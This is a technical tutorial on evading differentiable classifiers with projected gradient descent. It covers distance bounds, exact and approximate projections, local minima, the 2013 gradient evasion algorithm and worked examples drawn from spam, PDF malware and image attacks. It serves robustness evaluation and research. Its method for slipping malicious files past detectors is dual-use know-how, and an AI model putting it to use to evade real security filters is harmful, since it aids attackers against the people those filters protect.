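# Evading Differentiable Classifiers with Projected Gradient Descent: Distance Bounds, Projection and Local Minima

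## Evading a classifier as a constrained optimisation problem

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. In the oldest example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In a newer one, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice cause a neural network to misclassify a photograph. If the classifier derives its label from a smooth score, anyone who knows the classifier can work out which way to change the input, take a small step in that direction and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a correction after each step to keep the modified input within a set distance of the original. Researchers use PGD mainly to measure how robust classifiers are, on image benchmarks and on features extracted from files or messages.

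### Scores, gradients and distances

A classifier takes as input a vector x of numbers called features. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a PDF file, the features might be counts of the keywords in its internal structure. With two classes, the classifier f returns +1 for a malicious input and −1 for a legitimate one. It typically computes a continuous score g(x), where g is the discriminant function, and returns −1 if the score is below zero and +1 otherwise. The points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary.

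The gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of the score g. Each entry gives the rate at which g changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which g increases fastest, so an attacker who wants a malicious input to pass as legitimate moves the input in the opposite direction. For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w at every point. For neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs) with curved boundaries, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker must recompute it after every move.

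Many classifiers choose among more than two classes and compute a score for each; in a neural network, these raw scores are the logits. For this case, the survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the other classes. If g(x) is the first score minus the second, a negative value again means that the attack has worked.

The attacker also needs a measure of how much the input has changed. Four are in common use, and the change δ = (3, 0, −4) to a three-feature input tells them apart:

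- ℓ0 counts the features that differ, here 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature, here 4.

According to Biggio and Roli, bounding the ℓ1 distance on images tends to change a few pixels strongly, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise, whereas bounding the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance spreads a faint change over the whole image. The right choice depends on the application. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues want the distance to reflect the attacker's effort. If the keyword counts in a PDF can only go up, the ℓ1 distance is the number of keywords added.

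A distance bound, written d_max or ε, is rarely the only restriction. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. In their PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues allowed counts to rise but never to fall, because adding an embedded object is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. An attacker can also freeze the background of a photograph by setting the upper and lower limits of those pixels to their original values. The feasible set contains all inputs that satisfy the distance bound and every other constraint.

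### Two formulations

Start from a malicious input x₀ that the classifier labels correctly. One way to state the attacker's problem is to fix how far the input may move and then push the score as low as it will go:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The alternative fixes the outcome, a changed label, and asks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise d(x, x₀) subject to f(x) ≠ f(x₀)

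The first gives a maximum-confidence attack, since a score far below zero means a confident wrong label, and the second gives a minimum-distance attack. Both are subject to constraints such as the pixel range.

A made-up linear classifier with two features shows how minimum-distance and maximum-confidence attacks differ. Let g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and x₀ = (0.6, 0.55), so that g(x₀) = 2 and the label is malicious. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so moving one unit of ℓ2 distance against it lowers the score by 5. The boundary is therefore 0.4 away, at (0.36, 0.23), and a minimum-distance attack stops there or just past it. With d_max = 0.5, a maximum-confidence attack moves the full distance and ends at (0.3, 0.15), where the score is −0.5.

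If the operator of the filter becomes more cautious and flags everything that scores −0.1 or higher, the filter catches the input that barely crossed the boundary but not the other one. Biggio and colleagues argued for going well past the boundary because a slight adjustment of the decision threshold is enough to undo a bare crossing. In his lecture slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, Biggio (2022) adds that the attacker may not know exactly where the boundary is. If the attacker has only an imitation of the target, trained on similar data, an input just across the imitation's boundary may well be on the wrong side of the real one. Going further past the imitation's boundary allows for some of that error but requires a larger change to the input.

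The two formulations also measure different properties of a classifier. Minimum-distance attacks measure sensitivity, or how small a change can alter the label. For security assessments, Biggio and Roli prefer maximum-confidence attacks run at a series of increasing bounds, because these produce a curve showing how accuracy falls as the bound grows. They object that minimally perturbed inputs support statements only about an average perturbation, not about the worst case within a bound. This objection is valid for studies that report only the average. If the evaluator records the smallest evading distance for each test input, the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε (the share still classified correctly after the attack), and a single set of runs gives the whole curve.

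The choice between the two families of attack is less disputed in more recent work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) formulates evasion as minimising both a loss that penalises correct classification and the size of the perturbation, and places the two families at different points of the trade-off. Its benchmark compares attacks from both families by the robustness curves they produce. Biggio's slides now describe minimum-distance attacks as better suited to analysing robustness when the evaluator knows the classifier completely.

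### The projected gradient step

For the maximum-confidence problem, PGD starts at or near x₀ and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η ∇g(x_t) )

Here x_t is the input after t steps, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the feasible set with the closest point inside it and leaves all other points unchanged. Variants change the step direction or replace g with a training loss, but they still alternate between stepping and projecting.

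In the two-feature example, suppose η = 0.05, so that each step subtracts (0.15, 0.2). The first step moves the input from (0.6, 0.55) to (0.45, 0.35), which is 0.25 from the start and needs no correction. The second moves it to (0.3, 0.15), exactly at the distance limit of 0.5. A third would move it to (0.15, −0.05), which is beyond the limit and has a negative second feature. The closest feasible point is (0.3, 0.15), so the projection returns the input there, and further steps change nothing.

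This run ends at the best feasible point because the score is linear. In general, descent may reach only a local minimum, a point where g is no higher than at nearby feasible points, rather than a global minimum, where g is as low as anywhere in the feasible set. If the score is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the feasible set is convex too, every local minimum is also global. The scores of neural networks and of many SVMs are not convex. The gradient describes g only near the current point, so following it can lead to a local minimum even when g is much lower elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues noted when they proposed their attack that descent may stop at an input the classifier still labels malicious. Such a point is a bad local minimum if the feasible set does contain an evading input.

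### Why designers attack their own classifiers

Computing ∇g requires knowing the features, the type of classifier and its trained parameters, which the literature calls white-box access or perfect knowledge. Few real attackers know all of this, but the designer does, and most white-box attacks in the literature are the kind of test a designer would run. Biggio and Roli recommend the setting as a worst case, since an attacker who knows less should do no more damage. This reasoning assumes that the white-box attack comes close to the best solution. An attack stuck in a bad local minimum makes the classifier look safer than it is.

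The history of spam illustrates why designers attack their own systems. Biggio and Roli recount how, in 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, so spammers added noise to the images to defeat both. Designers who only react to attacks will always lag behind them, but they can instead simulate plausible attacks before deployment and fix the weaknesses they find. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, acknowledged that solving spammers' problems for them may look counterproductive, but argued that vulnerabilities have to be found before anyone can fix them. Regulation has since added another reason to test robustness carefully. Cinà and colleagues point to the European AI Act, which sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements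 for high-risk systems, so a flawed test could support a flawed certificate.

A simulated attack is only informative if it suits its target. In an example from Biggio and Roli's survey, Šrndić and Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and tried to evade it themselves. Against an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives a curved boundary, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious samples. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable to it.

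### Origins of the method and of its name

The minimum-distance formulation is the older of the two. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos et al., 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, and an adversary who incurs a cost for each feature changed. The adversary seeks the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost modified message that the classifier labels innocent. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but the paper gives a method for approximating it to any desired precision. The paper assumes that each side knows the other's parameters.

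Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption. Their attacker cannot see the parameters and can only submit inputs and observe the labels. The attacker tries to minimise a weighted ℓ1 distance from the message they would ideally send. For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that a polynomial number of queries suffices to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest distance, and that it is enough to change only the feature with the highest ratio of classifier weight to distance weight. Here ε is a chosen precision, not a distance bound. In the two-feature example with equal distance weights, this means lowering the second feature by 0.5, for an ℓ1 distance of 0.5, compared with 0.56 for the straight-line route to the boundary.

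*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) extended the result to classifiers that split the input space into two sets, at least one of them convex. This family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal data. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) stresses that the attacker need not reconstruct the boundary, which is hard in general, and can search directly for an evading input close to the one they would prefer to use. Neural networks and most kernel SVMs are not guaranteed to produce a convex set.

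Biggio and colleagues took the idea of following the gradient from work on interpreting medical classifiers. About a decade earlier, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland had asked how to change an input so that it looks more like the other class without irrelevant alterations. A classifier could separate the hippocampus shapes of schizophrenia patients from those of healthy people, and researchers wanted to see which deformation it relied on. Golland showed that for linear and RBF kernels, the direction of this change is the gradient of the classifier's score. Biggio and colleagues turned the method into an attack by adding a distance bound and a projection, and applied it to SVMs and neural networks.

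Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also started from interpretation, and reached gradient-based evasion independently in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping its pixels between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately because networks are not convex, yet for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They named such inputs "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

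The name PGD became common later. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues described a "basic iterative method" that changes every pixel by one brightness level per step and clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues observed that this multi-step attack is essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss. They ran it from many random starting points and trained networks on the inputs it found. Software libraries then made the name standard. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), in an edition revised after Mądry's paper, credits the PGD attack to Mądry and colleagues, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as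 PGD with an ℓ∞ bound and no random start.

Biggio and Roli object that projected-gradient attacks were in use years before this rediscovery. They are right about the algorithm, since the 2013 procedure already contains both the gradient step and the projection. Mądry and colleagues called PGD the standard method for large-scale constrained optimisation and did not present it as their invention. They contributed the random restarts, the training procedure and the evidence that it is hard to find a stronger attack using gradients alone.

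## The gradient-descent evasion algorithm of 2013, step by step

Algorithm 1 of the 2013 paper solves the maximum-confidence problem in ten lines. Its objective F is the score g minus a mimicry term, which rewards closeness to known legitimate samples and has a weight λ. With λ = 0 the term drops out, F is simply g, and the procedure becomes:

```
 1  k ← 0
 2  repeat
 3     k ← k + 1
 4     u ← ∇g(x_{k−1}) / ‖∇g(x_{k−1})‖
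 5     x_k ← x_{k−1} − t·u
 6     if d(x_k, x₀) > d_max then
 7        project x_k onto the boundary of the feasible set
 8     end if
 9  until g(x_k) − g(x_{k−1}) < ε
10  return x_k
```

The attacker supplies the malicious sample x₀, a step size t and a small positive tolerance ε, and has already chosen the distance d and the bound d_max. The letter k counts the steps.

Line 4 divides the gradient by its own length, leaving a vector of length 1 that gives only the direction. Line 5 moves the input a distance t in the opposite direction. Every step therefore has the same length, however steep the score is, whereas an update that subtracts η∇g(x) moves further where the score is steeper. If the gradient is zero, line 4 gives no direction. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, reprinted the algorithm and required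 only that g be differentiable almost everywhere. At isolated kinks, the attacker can use a subgradient, a slope that stands in for the missing derivative. They also noted that other standard optimisers, such as Newton's method, could solve the same problem.

Lines 6 to 8 bring the input back if the step has taken it too far from x₀. As written, line 6 checks only the distance, so the algorithm would not correct a step that stays within d_max but makes a pixel negative. The 2014 reprint adds a remark to line 7 that the projection also enforces any application-specific constraints. A later version for multiclass classifiers, in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017), drops the check and projects after every step, which is simpler and leaves feasible points unchanged.

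No line asks whether the label has changed, so the loop carries on past the decision boundary, as a maximum-confidence attack should.

### The gradient for three kinds of classifier

Only line 4 depends on the type of classifier. For a linear classifier, the gradient is always the weight vector w, so every step goes in the same direction.

A support vector machine computes its score by comparing the input with its training samples:

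g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here xᵢ is a training sample, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and the kernel k measures similarity. The weights αᵢ come out of training. They are zero for every sample that lies comfortably on the correct side of the boundary, so the sum usually involves only part of the training set. Since x appears only inside the kernel, the gradient is

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

and the attacker needs only the derivative of the kernel with respect to x.

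With the linear kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, that derivative is xᵢ, so the sum is Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, which is the weight vector w again.

The polynomial kernel is k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ. By the chain rule, its derivative is p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ. Each training sample still contributes its own direction xᵢ, but the size of the contribution now depends on x.

For the RBF kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), the exponent has derivative −2γ(x − xᵢ), which gives

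∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

A step against ∇g moves the input away from malicious training samples and towards legitimate ones, and each sample's effect depends on its distance from the input. In an example with one feature, γ = 1 and b = 0, there is a malicious training sample at 1 and a legitimate one at 0, both with αᵢ = 1. An input at 0.8 has a similarity of 0.961 to the malicious sample and 0.527 to the legitimate one, so it scores 0.434. The malicious sample contributes 0.384 to the gradient and the legitimate one 0.844. Both contributions are positive, so descent lowers the feature towards the boundary at 0.5. At large distances, the exponential makes both contributions very small.

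The neural network in the 2013 paper has one hidden layer. Hidden unit k computes δ_k(x) = σ(v_k·x), where v_k holds the unit's weights and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is g(x) = σ(Σ_k w_k δ_k(x)). (Constant terms inside the sigmoids would not alter the form of the gradient.) The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so a small increase in feature f changes the output of hidden unit k at the rate δ_k(1 − δ_k)v_kf. Passing these changes through the output unit gives

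∂g/∂x_f = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σ_k w_k δ_k(x)(1 − δ_k(x)) v_kf

Biggio's slides give the formula for this score alongside the rule that a negative score means legitimate. A sigmoid output is never negative, so under that rule the network would classify every input as malicious. Subtracting the decision threshold, for example 0.5, from the score fixes this. The subtraction does not change the gradient, so it affects only the point at which the attack counts as a success, not the path it takes.

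The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 on the boundary but about 0.001 when the network assigns a 99.9% probability that the input is malicious. It multiplies every feature's derivative equally, so the division in line 4 cancels it and the step keeps its full length. However, the score used by the stopping test in line 9 still barely changes where the factor is small.

Deeper networks don't need a gradient formula derived by hand, because standard software computes their derivatives automatically. Melis and colleagues attacked the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, in which a deep network turns an image into 4,096 features and a separate classifier assigns the label. They multiplied the classifier's gradient with respect to those features by the derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) suggests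 using either more complex attacks or gradient descent on a differentiable substitute.

### A run on a linear classifier

In this example, g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the malicious sample is x₀ = (1, 1), with an ℓ2 bound of 1, a step size of 0.5 and no other constraints. The gradient (2, 1) has length √5 ≈ 2.236, so the unit vector in line 4 is (0.894, 0.447) at every step. Before any projection, each step subtracts (0.447, 0.224) from the input and 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.118 from the score.

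| Step | Point after line 5 | Distance from x₀ | Point after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.553, 0.776) | 0.5 | unchanged | 0.882 |
| 2 | (0.106, 0.553) | 1 | unchanged | −0.236 |
| 3 | (−0.342, 0.329) | 1.5 | (0.106, 0.553) | −0.236 |

The second step crosses the decision boundary and lands exactly on the distance limit, so the projection undoes every later step. No input within the bound has a lower score, because the run has moved the full allowed distance in the direction of steepest descent. With a different step size, the run would reach the same point in more or fewer steps.

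The run moves the input further than evasion requires. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest ℓ2 change that moves an input to the boundary of a linear classifier. In the notation used here, this change is −g(x₀)w/‖w‖², with length |g(x₀)|/‖w‖. In the example, it is (−0.8, −0.4), with length 2/√5 ≈ 0.894, and it moves the input to (0.2, 0.6), where the score is zero. A zero score still counts as malicious, so the input must go slightly past that point to evade the classifier. *DeepFool* lengthens the change by 2% for this reason, which here would give a score of −0.04.

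We can also use the distance of 0.894 to tell whether a failed attack missed an evading input or had none within its bound. With a bound of 0.85, the algorithm would end at a score of about 0.1 and the label would stay malicious. That would be the correct result, because no evading input exists within 0.85 of x₀.

### The stopping test

In the table, the loop runs until the score settles, but line 9 as printed doesn't do this. It ends the loop when the new value of F minus the old value is less than ε. A successful step lowers F, so the difference is negative and always less than the positive tolerance ε. The loop would continue only after a step that raised F by at least ε. In the example, the first step gives 0.882 − 2 = −1.118, so the loop would end there and return (0.553, 0.776), which the classifier still labels malicious, although one more step would have evaded it.

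Most plausibly, the two terms are swapped or an absolute value is missing, and the loop should end once the decrease is small. The 2014 reprint has the same line, so it does not settle the matter. However, the handwritten-digit attack in both publications ran for 500 iterations, which the printed test would not have allowed. Later algorithms from the same research group compare the absolute change with the tolerance, including those in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the work of Melis and colleagues, and the group's published solver, by Biggio and Demontis, in *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd*. With either correction, the example stops after the third step, when the score no longer changes.

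The two corrections are not equivalent, because a step of fixed length can overshoot a minimum and raise the score. Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), in *Subgradient Methods*, call this the constant step length rule. They show that for a convex function, the best value found eventually comes within Gγ/2 of the optimum, where γ is the step length and G is an upper bound on the gradient's length. Shorter steps therefore allow a more precise answer but take longer to reach it. The guarantee applies to the best point visited, which may not be the last.

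Suppose an input has one feature, the score is g(x) = x² − 0.02, and the attack starts at x = 1 with steps of 0.3 and a large distance bound. The input moves to 0.7, 0.4 and then 0.1, where the score is −0.01 and the attack succeeds. The next step overshoots the minimum and reaches −0.2, where the score is 0.02 and the label is malicious again. A test for a small decrease would stop the attack here because the score has risen, and line 10 would return the failed input. A test for a small absolute change would never stop it, because the input would keep alternating between 0.1 and −0.2.

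An iteration limit and a record of the best point so far deal with this. Severi and Oprea (2021), in their course notes *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, regard the limit as necessary in case the run does not converge, and Boyd and Mutapcic describe keeping the record as common practice. The solver by Biggio and Demontis has both, stopping after 200 iterations by default and returning the point with the lowest objective value. In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd*, Biggio, Demontis and Melis use a standard projected gradient solver of this kind for their multi-class extension of the 2013 attack.

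The iteration limit can also stop the search before it reaches evasion. Biggio and Demontis step along the raw gradient instead of a unit vector, with a default step size of 0.001. On the linear example, each step would move the input by only 0.0022 and lower the score by 0.005. Evasion would take about 400 steps, twice the default limit, so the solver would return an input that still scored about 1. A user who kept the defaults might wrongly conclude that the classifier had withstood the attack.

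*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* removes the need to pick a step size by hand. At each step, its algorithm searches for the size that gives the best objective value after projection, trying at most 20 values. The runs had a limit of 1,000 steps but typically converged after about a hundred. On the linear example, a single step would be enough, because any sufficiently long step projects to (0.106, 0.553).

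### Turning a "3" into a "7"

The 2013 paper demonstrates the algorithm first on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then on malicious PDF files. In the MNIST example, the classifier is a linear SVM trained on 100 randomly chosen images to distinguish a "3", treated as the malicious class, from a "7". The attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier and starts from a "3" that it labels correctly. The 2014 account and the documentation of the group's software both describe a linear SVM, although one of Biggio's slides describes an SVM with an RBF kernel.

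The attack had to keep each of the 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the ℓ1 distance from the original image could not exceed 5000/255, or about 19.6. On the original scale of 0 to 255, this allows a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn roughly 20 pixels from black to white or shift every pixel by about 6 levels. Each iteration increased the ℓ1 distance by 10/255, so the attack reached the limit after exactly 500 iterations. Scaling the gradient to unit ℓ2 length instead would have produced steps of varying ℓ1 length.

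The published figure shows the original "3", the first version that the classifier took for a "7", and the version after 500 iterations. The classifier reliably mislabelled the altered images, although Biggio and colleagues saw only a weak resemblance to a "7" in them. In *AdversariaLib*, the open-source library that implements the attack, Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) wrote that the altered digits did not resemble a "7" at all. They also noted that the first misclassification required few changes.

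The formula for the linear SVM's gradient helps explain this. The weight vector is a weighted sum of training "3"s minus a weighted sum of training "7"s, so the score falls when the attack removes ink where the "3"s tend to have it or adds ink where the "7"s tend to have it. With λ = 0, nothing in the objective requires the result to look like a "3" or a "7". Biggio and colleagues described the attack as succeeding by making the image dissimilar to the malicious class.

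The demonstration shows the attack on a single image and gives no success rate. It is also an easy case for gradient descent, because a linear score on a convex feasible set has no bad local minima.

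## Projecting a modified input back into the allowed region

The handwritten-digit attack had to respect two limits, an ℓ1 bound and the pixel range, and Algorithm 1 handles both with a single instruction to project. Projecting means finding the nearest allowed input, which takes one multiplication for some limits but is an optimisation problem as hard as the attack itself for others. Shortcuts are common, and some make an attack miss evading inputs that lie well within the bound.

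The projection of a point u onto the feasible set S is itself the solution of a minimisation:

Π(u) = the z in S that minimises ‖z − u‖₂

The distance in this formula is normally ℓ2 (straight-line), even when the bound uses a different distance. With an ℓ1 bound, for example, the projection is the allowed input closest to u in ℓ2 distance.

### Clipping, rescaling and soft-thresholding

Let x be the original input and δ = u − x the total change after the latest step. The example δ = (3, 0, −4) with a bound of ε = 2 shows how to project under each distance.

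An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each feature separately, so the projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. The result is (2, 0, −2).

For an ℓ2 bound, the projection shrinks the whole change by one factor and keeps its direction:

δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

Here δ has length 5, so the factor is 0.4 and the result is (1.2, 0, −1.6). *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies this formula after every step to limit the total energy of a disturbance added to audio.

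An ℓ1 bound calls for soft-thresholding. The projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets entries smaller than λ to zero:

sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λ, 0), with λ chosen so that the sizes add up to ε

The rule follows from the minimisation. A penalty of λ per unit of change keeps the total within ε. An entry of size a then shrinks to the size w that minimises ½(a − w)² + λw, which is a − λ, or zero if a is smaller than λ.

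Sorting the sizes gives λ. In the example they are 4, 3 and 0. If only the largest entry stayed nonzero, λ would be 4 − 2 = 2, but subtracting 2 would leave the entry of size 3 nonzero too. With two nonzero entries, λ = (4 + 3 − 2)/2 = 2.5, which keeps the entry of size 0 at zero, so the result is (0.5, 0, −1.5). With a bound of 1, λ would be 3 and the result (0, 0, −1). Sorting takes most of the time, about d log d operations for d features. An ℓ1 projection sets small changes to zero, which is one reason ℓ1 attacks tend to alter few pixels.

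### One nearest point or several

All three sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a set stays inside that set. A convex set never has two points nearest to u. If a and b were both nearest, then u, a and b would form a triangle with two equal sides, and the midpoint of a and b would be closer to u than either of them. That midpoint is also in the set because the set is convex, so a and b could not have been nearest.

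This argument fails for non-convex sets. Suppose the attacker may change only one of two features (an ℓ0 bound of 1), and the proposed change is (0.5, 0.5). The allowed changes (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally near to it. A program has to pick one, and its choice may determine whether the attack succeeds. The result is also unstable, because a tiny difference in the proposed change can switch the projection from one feature to the other. This can't happen on a convex set, where the projections of two points are never farther apart than the points themselves.

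### A distance bound and a pixel range together

The overlap of two convex sets is convex, so it still has only one nearest point. However, being able to project onto each set separately does not mean we can project onto their overlap.

Projection is simple with an ℓ∞ bound because the distance bound and the valid input range each limit every feature separately. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives each pixel a lower limit of max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and an upper limit of min(xᵢ + ε, 1). Clipping each pixel to these limits gives the exact projection.

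ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds tie the features together. If one pixel turns fully white before it has used its share of the budget, the remainder should go to other pixels. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out how to do this for ℓ1. Let γᵢ be the room that feature i has in the direction of its proposed change: 1 − xᵢ if it is to rise, xᵢ if it is to fall. The exact projection is

zᵢ = xᵢ + sign(uᵢ − xᵢ) · max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

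This is soft-thresholding with a ceiling on each entry. If clipping u to the pixel range brings it within ε of x, then λ = 0. Otherwise, λ is the value at which the changes add up to exactly ε. Their sum decreases piecewise linearly as λ grows, and the slope changes only where the change to a feature drops below its ceiling (at λ = |uᵢ − xᵢ| − γᵢ) or reaches zero (at λ = |uᵢ − xᵢ|). The algorithm sorts these 2d values, goes through them until it finds the segment on which the sum equals ε, and solves a linear equation there. This again takes time of order d log d.

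A single multiplier is enough because only one constraint links the features. *FairRARI* (2026), a paper on fairness in the PageRank ranking algorithm, uses a textbook theorem by Beck with the same structure. To project a point onto the intersection of a box and the hyperplane a·x = b, one shifts the point by a multiple of a, clips it to the box, and adjusts the multiple until the equation holds.

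Earlier ℓ1 attacks by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini and colleagues projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, instead of computing the exact projection. The resulting point is feasible because clipping only moves features back towards their original values. But Croce and Hein proved that this point is never further from x in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection. It is strictly closer whenever u lies outside the ball, the ball projection lands outside the pixel range, and the exact projection uses the whole budget. They describe part of the feasible set as hidden from the attack.

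With x = (0.9, 0.5), u = (1.5, 0.9) and ε = 0.4, the proposed change is (0.6, 0.4), but the first feature can increase by only 0.1. The exact projection has λ = 0.1. It increases the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, which gives (1.0, 0.8) and uses the whole budget. The shortcut ignores the limit on the first feature when it computes λ and gets 0.3, so its ball projection is (1.2, 0.6). Clipping then reduces the first feature to 1.0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the result is (1.0, 0.6), which uses only half the budget.

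Further steps may not make up the loss. Suppose the score is g(z) = 4.4 − 3z₁ − 2z₂, so that x scores 0.7, and the step size is 0.2. Each step adds (0.6, 0.4), and the first step lands exactly on u. With the exact projection, the attack stays at (1.0, 0.8), where the score is −0.2 and the input evades the classifier. With the shortcut, the attack returns to (1.0, 0.6) after every step, so the score stays at 0.2 and an evaluator would record the classifier as robust at this input. With a step size of 0.05, the shortcut would reach (1.0, 0.75), where the score is −0.1, so the size of the hidden region depends on the step size.

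The shortcut works better with its steps reversed. Clipping u first gives (1.0, 0.9), a total change of 0.5, and soft-thresholding then subtracts 0.05 from each feature.

| Projection | Point after the first step | Budget used | ℓ2 distance from u | Score once the attack settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.51 | −0.2 |
| Ball, then clip | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Clip, then ball | (0.95, 0.85) | 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.1 |

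Clipping first is still not exact, but it uses the full budget whenever the exact projection does. The result always stays in the pixel range, because soft-thresholding only makes changes smaller.

### How much the projection matters in practice

Croce and Hein ran four ℓ1 attacks for 100 iterations each, with both the exact projection and the ball-first shortcut, on two robust networks and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The gain was slight for the two older attacks and large for their own ℓ1-APGD, an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD, which is a form of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. The gain was clearest on the network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks.

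"Mind the Box" reports the comparison as curves, without a number for the effect of the projection alone. On the ℓ2-trained network, ℓ1-APGD reduced robust accuracy to 27.1% at ε = 12, compared with 32.3% for Tramèr and Boneh's attack. But the two attacks also choose their steps differently, so the projection accounts for only part of the 5.2-point difference.

Croce and Hein ran a simulation that helps explain the results. They drew random images, applied steps that changed different numbers of features, and measured how far from the original each projection ended. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, but the shortcut landed deep inside it when a step changed fewer than about 50 features. Tramèr and Boneh's attack changes only 31 of the 3,072 features at a time, so few features share a large step and many of them reach the limits of the pixel range. The range also matters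 more for ℓ1 than for other distances because ℓ1 bounds are large. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

The same problem affects attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, which searches at random by changing square patches of an image. The original version places each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the pixel range, which Croce and Hein found to work poorly for ℓ1. Their version instead projects onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range.

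As a simple shortcut, an evaluator can clip first instead of computing the exact projection. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested this order with an ℓ1 budget, a separate limit on each pixel and the pixel range. Their attack succeeded on 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images with the clip-first order and 19.4% with the exact projection. The figures were 37.9% and 37.7% on CIFAR-100, and 36.8% and 37.2% on ImageNet. These differences are too small to matter for most purposes, at least with limits like theirs, where no pixel could change by much more than 18/255.

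Clipping only once, after the attack has finished, lowers its success rate far more. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat combined a total ℓ1 budget of 4 with a cap of 16/255 on the change to each value. They enforced both limits exactly with the soft-threshold-and-clip formula, finding λ by bisection (repeatedly halving the interval that contains it). On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Auto-PGD succeeded 92% of the time when it projected after each step, but 47% when it ran without the cap and they clipped the finished result. For the fast minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest evading change, success fell from 92% to 4%. Such an attack ends barely past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the change is likely to undo the evasion. When clipping happens only at the end, the attack cannot shift its budget to other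 pixels. These gaps of 45 and 88 points therefore measure the benefit of projecting during the search, and are little evidence of how exact and approximate formulas compare.

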